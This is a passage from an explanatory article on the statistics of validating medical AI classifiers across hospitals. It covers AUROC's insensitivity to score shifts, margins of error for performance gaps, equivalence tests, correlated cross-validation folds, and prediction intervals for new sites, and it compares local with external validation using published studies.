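Adding the same amount to every patient's score leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC cannot detect it. It can change the diagnoses completely. Suppose that at hospital A a model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The researchers call a patient sick if the score is above 1.5. At hospital B a different scanner raises every score by 1, and the researchers keep the same cut-off:

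| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Error rate, half the patients sick | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Healthy patients called sick | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Sick patients missed | 30.9% | 6.7% |

The gap is zero in both AUROC and error rate, even though the model now raises more than four times as many false alarms. Only the equal error rates are a coincidence of the chosen numbers. If the scanner had lowered every score by 1 instead, the AUROC would still have been 0.92, but the model would have missed 69% of the sick patients.

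Zhao and colleagues' coding agent also built a model that warns radiologists about collapsed lungs near the top of the chest. With one fixed cut-off, it raised a false alert for 3.65% of normal lung tops in the internal test, 1.71% in Nagoya and 2.59% in Aachen, Germany. A stricter cut-off lowered the three rates to 1.71%, 0.67% and 0.71%. Both external hospitals had lower false-alert rates than the internal test, but a model can also raise fewer false alerts because its scores have dropped and it is missing more disease. A hospital needs the sensitivity at the same cut-off to tell whether this has happened.

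### How far a small gap should change an opinion

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to weigh a small gap in error as evidence about whether a model relies on an artefact. They divide the probability of a small gap if the model relies on an artefact by the probability of a small gap if it does not. Multiplying this likelihood ratio by the odds of artefact reliance before the test gives the odds afterwards.

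As an invented example, suppose a small gap in error has probability 0.4 if a model relies on an artefact and 0.8 if it does not. The second figure is below 1 because a sound model can have a large gap for other reasons, such as case mix. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If researchers initially thought it 50% likely that their model relied on an artefact, a small gap lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability to 33%.

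A large gap in error between the datasets would have been stronger evidence. The probability of a large gap is 0.6 for models that rely on artefacts and 0.2 for other models, so observing one would triple the odds that the model relies on artefacts, raising the probability from 50% to 75%.

The conclusion also depends on how likely overfitting seemed before the test. When all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, researchers might reasonably start with an 80% probability that the model has overfitted. A small difference in error should lower that estimate only to 67%.

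If both datasets share the artefact, a model that relies on it is as likely to show a small difference in error as one that doesn't. The probability is 0.8 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a 50% suspicion that the model relies on the artefact stays at 50%.

Usually researchers do not know whether an artefact is shared. The figure of 0.4 could come from a mixture in which one-third of artefact-reliant models use a shared artefact and have a small gap with probability 0.8, and the rest use one that differs between hospitals and have a small gap with probability 0.2:

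⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.4

A small gap in error makes it less likely that the model relies on artefacts that differ between hospitals, so shared artefacts account for more of the remaining suspicion. After the first small gap, the suspicion is 33%, and two-thirds of it concerns shared artefacts. If the same model then has a small gap at a third hospital where the shared artefact is also present, the suspicion falls only to 27%. It never falls below 25%, however many such hospitals the researchers add, because models with a shared artefact pass every test as often as sound models do.

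A test designed for a particular artefact can provide much stronger evidence. If only 5% of models that rely on drains would do well on patients without drains, and 80% of other models would, a good result lowers the probability that a model relies on drains from 50% to about 6%. It barely changes the probability that the model relies on any other artefact.

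## Chance, sample size and the number of sites

Researchers measure the performance gap between datasets on a limited number of patients, so chance can create a gap or hide a real one. The result also depends on which hospitals they happen to choose, and adding patients from the same hospitals doesn't reduce that source of chance variation. Only including more hospitals does.

### The margin of error of a gap

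When a team measures accuracy on two separate groups of patients, the standard error of the difference is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. With 200 patients in each group and an accuracy of about 85% in both, the standard error is 3.6 points and the margin is ±7 points. If the observed gap is one point, the model may really have lost 8 points on the second dataset or gained 6.

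Reducing the margin to ±1 point would take about 9,800 patients in each dataset. Enlarging only one dataset helps little. With 10,000 patients in the first and 200 in the second, the margin is still ±5 points.

The transfer loss needs a different formula, because it compares two models on the same n patients:

standard error = √[(d − t²)/n]

Here t is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of patients for whom exactly one of the models is right. If d is 10% and t is one percentage point, the margin with 200 patients is ±4.4 points. If d is 2%, the margin is ±2 points.

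Many test sets are far smaller than 200. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, describes a model of leukaemia relapse whose developers trained it on 44 of their 54 patients. With ten patients left for testing, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points.

*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) reviewed studies comparing models that combine several kinds of data with models that use only one. Fewer than half of those studies reported any measure of uncertainty for the difference between the two.

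### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that there is no difference and check whether the data contradict this. A small study rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, even when it is false. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% at hospital A and 80% at hospital B, so that it makes a third more mistakes at B. If researchers test it on 200 patients at each hospital, they have only about a 26% chance of finding a significant difference. In the other 74% of such studies, they would report that performance did not differ significantly.

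Van Calster and colleagues criticise the related habit of declaring a model "validated" if the 95% confidence interval of its AUROC in the new data includes the original AUROC. The smallest studies have the widest intervals, so they pass this test most easily.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 5 points, and assume that the real difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. To test this assumption, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

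With 200 patients at each hospital and an observed gap of one point, the 90% interval runs from −4.9 to 6.9 points, so the model fails. It would fail even with an observed gap of zero. With 1,000 patients at each hospital and the same one-point gap, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points, and the model passes. If the researchers care only about a loss of accuracy, they can run a non-inferiority test, which uses only the upper end of the interval.

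Researchers must set the margin before they see the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit almost any gap. The margin should reflect how many extra wrong diagnoses a clinic would tolerate. Passing the test shows only that the two accuracies are close, so a model that performs poorly on both datasets can also pass.

### A two-way test with 78 people

Takeoka, Yada and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory evaluation of electroencephalogram-derived features for classification of mild cognitive impairment*, ran a two-way test small enough for chance to affect the results greatly. They tried to detect mild cognitive impairment, a decline in mental function not severe enough to count as dementia, from one minute of resting EEG (the brain's electrical activity, recorded through scalp electrodes). The Japanese dataset had 7 people with the impairment and 10 healthy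 people, and the Iranian dataset had 29 and 32.

For the internal results they used nested leave-one-out cross-validation. They set one participant aside, selected features and trained a model using only the others, tested it on that participant, and repeated this for everyone. These are the numbers of correct classifications:

| Trained on | Tested on Japanese participants | Tested on Iranian participants |
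|---|---|---|
| Japanese dataset | 15 of 17 (88.24%) | 25 of 61 (40.98%) |
| Iranian dataset | 10 of 17 (58.82%) | 51 of 61 (83.61%) |

The formula for two separate groups gives the margins below. The formula is rough for a group of 17, so the last column adds the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true accuracies were equal.

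| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, trained on Japanese data | 47.3 points | ±19.7 | 0.0007 |
| Fall in accuracy, trained on Iranian data | 24.8 points | ±25.2 | 0.045 |
| Between the two external accuracies | 17.8 points | ±26.5 | 0.27 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the first fall. The second fall is borderline, because the rough interval just includes zero and the exact test just excludes it. The difference between the two directions is well within chance, so the study gives no good reason to think that the Iranian dataset is better for training. The transfer losses, 42.6 points on the Iranian participants and 29.4 on the Japanese ones, do not show which dataset is better either, because the 29.4-point loss amounts to five people.

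Neither external result shows any useful skill. The model tested on the Japanese participants was right for 10 of 17, the same score as labelling them all healthy. The model trained on Japanese data labelled 53 of the 61 Iranian participants as impaired, and correctly labelled only 2 of the 32 healthy ones.

The internal and external figures come from different classifiers, which complicates the comparison. For the external tests, Takeoka and colleagues used 34 features, selected with the Iranian data, in a classifier chosen because it did well within both datasets. Each external test therefore used features chosen partly from its own test participants' data. This should have inflated the external results, so it cannot explain why they were so poor.

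The internal accuracies are probably too high. Nested cross-validation kept each test participant out of the feature selection, but the researchers still chose which frequency band and algorithm to report after seeing how well the alternatives did. When they repeated the within-dataset analysis with the minute of EEG before or after the original one, accuracy fell to between 41% and 61%. The participants, equipment and recording session were the same, so differences between Japan and Iran cannot explain the fall. It suggests that much of the original accuracy came from chance patterns in one minute of recording, which is overfitting in the narrow sense.

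On average, only 4% of the features selected in at least one dataset were also selected in the other. Real differences between the Japanese and Iranian participants may have contributed to the low overlap, since impaired participants were on average seven years older than healthy ones in the Japanese dataset and two years older in the Iranian one.

### Training runs and cross-validation folds

The margins above are for a fixed trained model. Training a neural network with another random seed gives a different model, which may transfer better or worse. Suppose a network's external accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team tests it on 200 patients, which adds a standard error of 2.5 points. One run then estimates the typical accuracy of the training recipe with a standard error of √(3² + 2.5²), or 3.9 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 2.7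 points. More runs cannot reduce it below 2.5 points, because every run uses the same 200 patients.

A hospital that plans to install one trained network needs to know only that network's error. When a study evaluates a training procedure instead, the error depends on both the random seed and the choice of training patients. Retraining with different seeds does not show how much the choice of patients affects the error.

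Cross-validation folds can make results look more certain than they are. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten models share eight-ninths of their training patients, so the ten results are not independent. If σ² is the variance of one fold's result and ρ is the correlation between folds, the variance of the average over K folds is

σ² × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K

A team that treats the folds as independent will on average estimate this variance as σ²(1 − ρ)/K. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is about 1.45 times the estimate (√(1.9/0.9)).

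In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in 204 of 210 leading-journal studies that had compared models across folds. To measure its effect, they compared pairs of models built to be equally good on average. A valid test should find a significant difference in at most 5% of such comparisons. With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the usual tests found a significant difference in about 19%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times, as is often recommended for stability, raised this to 77%.

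To address this, they split the patients at random into two halves, run cross-validation separately in each, and repeat this with new splits. The halves share no patients, so each split gives two independent results, which researchers can use to estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. However, each model trains on less than half the data, so the test compares the models at a smaller training size.

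A similar mistake can occur in external validation. If a team tests its five cross-validation models on the same 120 outside patients, the spread of the five scores shows how much the models differ, not how the scores would change with another 120 patients, let alone at another hospital.

### One hospital is one draw

Suppose a model's true AUROC varies between hospitals around an average, with standard deviation τ (tau). A test at one hospital also has a sampling error, with standard error s. The result then differs from the average over all hospitals with a standard deviation of

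√(τ² + s²)

Testing more patients at the same hospital reduces s but does not change τ. A test on a million patients from one hospital measures the model's performance there almost perfectly, but it is still a sample of only one hospital.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, show how widely a model's performance can vary between hospitals. They used 50,106 intensive-care stays at 46 hospitals in the eICU database, trained one model to predict in-hospital death with data from half the hospitals, and tested it on each of the others. The AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 at the new hospitals. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43.

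Some of this range is sampling error. The smallest hospitals had about 500 stays, and if 9% of those patients died, an estimate of a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about ±0.07. That could explain the best score but is unlikely to explain the worst.

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used the same database to study how models transfer from one hospital to another. Their data covered 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals, but they tested transfers only among the ten largest. They used 1,631 stays from each so that hospital size could not affect the results, and repeated every transfer with 100 random samples.

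The median fall in AUROC was only 0.018, but the AUROC fell by more than 0.065 in a quarter of the results and rose by more than 0.032 in another quarter. A team that tested only one pair of hospitals could therefore have reported a serious loss, no loss or an improvement. Models from the largest hospital did worse than most when transferred, with a median fall of 0.087.

Chance probably widened the spread of these gaps. Singh and colleagues calculated each internal AUROC on a tenth of the hospital's sample, about 163 stays, which at typical death rates would include only 6 to 15 deaths. The external AUROCs come from much larger groups, but the middle half of them still ranged from 0.778 to 0.832. The middle half of the calibration slopes ranged from 0.725 to 0.983, so most models' predictions were too extreme.

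When the hospitals were pooled into four regions of the United States, with 5,000 stays from each, the median fall in AUROC shrank to 0.001, and the middle half of the changes lay between −0.017 and 0.016. Pooling averages out differences between hospitals, and larger samples reduce sampling error, but the two effects cannot be separated in this study. Either way, a small gap between two regions is weak evidence of how a model will do at any one hospital.

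### Leaving out one source at a time

Before looking for an outside dataset, a team with data from several hospitals can estimate this variation with leave-source-out cross-validation, in which each hospital in turn is left out of training and used for testing.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how well cross-validation predicts performance at a new source. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, with labels for 16 diagnoses and normal rhythm. They set one source aside and used the other four to estimate the AUROC, both by leave-source-out cross-validation and by ordinary four-fold cross-validation, which mixes patients from all four sources in every fold. Then they trained a model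 on the four sources, tested it on the fifth, and compared the result with both estimates.

The table shows the errors of the two estimates across the five test sources. A positive mean error means that the estimate was too optimistic on average. The typical error is the root mean square, which includes both bias and scatter.

| Model | Mean error, ordinary | Mean error, leave-source-out | Typical error, ordinary | Typical error, leave-source-out |
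|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | less than 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for all four types of model. Leaving out whole sources removed nearly all of this bias for three of them. It made the estimate for the transformer too pessimistic, which can happen because each model in this test trains on three sources, while the final model trains on four.

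The typical error shrank much less than the bias did. For the residual network, the leave-source-out estimate was right on average but was still typically off by 0.137 from the AUROC at the new source, which is large enough that a model estimated to be good could be mediocre there. With only five test sources, these figures are uncertain, and three of the sources are Chinese.

The same shortage of sites makes estimates of τ imprecise. If a team calculates the standard deviation of the AUROC across five hospitals, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated value, even before accounting for sampling error within each hospital.

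### Predicting performance at a new site

A confidence interval for a model's average AUROC shows how precisely researchers know the average. A hospital considering the model needs a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true AUROC at a new site 95% of the time:

estimated average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the standard error of the average across sites. As the number of sites grows, SE shrinks towards zero and the margin shrinks towards 1.96τ, but never below it.

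van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, estimated τ from a registry of cardiovascular prediction models. They analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models. Most models had too few validations for a separate estimate (51% had only one), so the researchers estimated how τ is distributed across all of them. Its average was about 0.055. Even at 0.05, the margin is about ±0.10 however many validations a model has had.

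One example is CRUSADE, a score for the risk of major bleeding after a heart attack. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more validations, the average over all nine was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first. The prediction interval for a new site runs from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.89, so the AUROC there could fall well below 0.77.

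The formula also shows that a fixed number of patients gives a better prediction for a new hospital when they are spread over several hospitals. Suppose a very large test at one hospital gives an AUROC of 0.80 with a sampling error of 0.01, and τ is 0.055. The confidence interval for that hospital is 0.78 to 0.82. The prediction interval for another hospital is 0.65 to 0.95, because the tested hospital and the new one can each differ from the average. Testing four times as many patients at the first hospital would barely change the prediction interval. If the original number of patients were spread over ten hospitals and the average were the same, the prediction interval would be 0.69 to 0.91.

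When researchers have only one or two validations, standard software often sets τ to zero, which makes the prediction interval far too narrow. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested several methods by predicting the result of each model's next validation. Setting τ to 0.055 gave intervals that contained close to 95% of the results, even after a single validation. That value comes from cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015, so it is only a starting point for a scan classifier. It also includes harmless differences in case mix, which the team could not separate from faults in the models because they had no data on individual patients.

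Calibration can vary even more. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that was tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The prediction interval for its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.87, and the interval for its ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

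### Whether local validation should replace external validation

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from such results that no model is ever validated once and for all. Patients differ between hospitals, staff measure predictors and outcomes differently, and both change over time, so a single external validation covers only one place and period. As an example of change over time, they cite EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start of a ten-year period, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a team that monitored only discrimination would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual death rates.

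Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that researchers choose external datasets because they are available, and that such datasets may not resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also rely on how a hospital delivers care. They write that if a model that predicts readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to question how that was possible.

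In their proposal, each hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the predictions and comparing them with patients' outcomes. The hospital uses these data to adjust the model, and repeats the validation for as long as the model is in use. This deals directly with τ, because the hospital measures its own AUROC instead of predicting it from other sites.

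This approach requires enough labelled patients at every hospital. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) lists local data and labels as a condition. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. Where 5% of patients die, that means 2,000 to 4,000 patients for each round, which could take a small hospital years to collect, and by then the early patients may no longer represent current ones.

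Validation also becomes harder once doctors act on a model's predictions. If a warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the prediction of death looks like a mistake. Running the model in silent mode, where doctors don't see its predictions, avoids this problem only for the first round of validation.

Local validation also cannot reveal an artefact that is stable at the hospital, such as the metal marker at hospital A, but a test at another hospital could reveal it before anyone used the model.

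Defenders of external validation stress that it screens out poor models. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, expect prediction models to be produced on an industrial scale, and no hospital could run silent trials of them all. Collins and colleagues cite the Framingham score for heart disease, which was officially recommended in Britain when an independent validation found that its risk estimates were systematically wrong there and that using it at the treatment thresholds of the time brought no net benefit.

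If τ is 0.055 and the test is large enough to ignore sampling error, a model with an average AUROC of 0.60 would score 0.75 or more at a randomly chosen hospital only about 0.3% of the time, so one external test is enough to reject nearly all such models. A model with an average of 0.75 would score 0.80 or more about 18% of the time, so one test is a poor way to distinguish a fair model from a good one. These figures assume that the test hospital does not share an artefact with the training data.

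The two sides agree more than the word "replaced" implies. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend validating a model locally before a hospital uses it, and monitoring it afterwards. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place where it was developed, and adds that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. Collins and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues both object to journals requiring an external validation with every new model, because this encourages researchers to run a small or unrepresentative test, or to report only a favourable one.

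Johnson and colleagues compared their shared model with new models trained only on patients from the largest of their test hospitals. A local model trained on 2,400 patients had an AUROC of 0.796, while the shared model had 0.849. The hospital would have done better to keep the shared model and use its own patients to test and recalibrate it than to train a new one.
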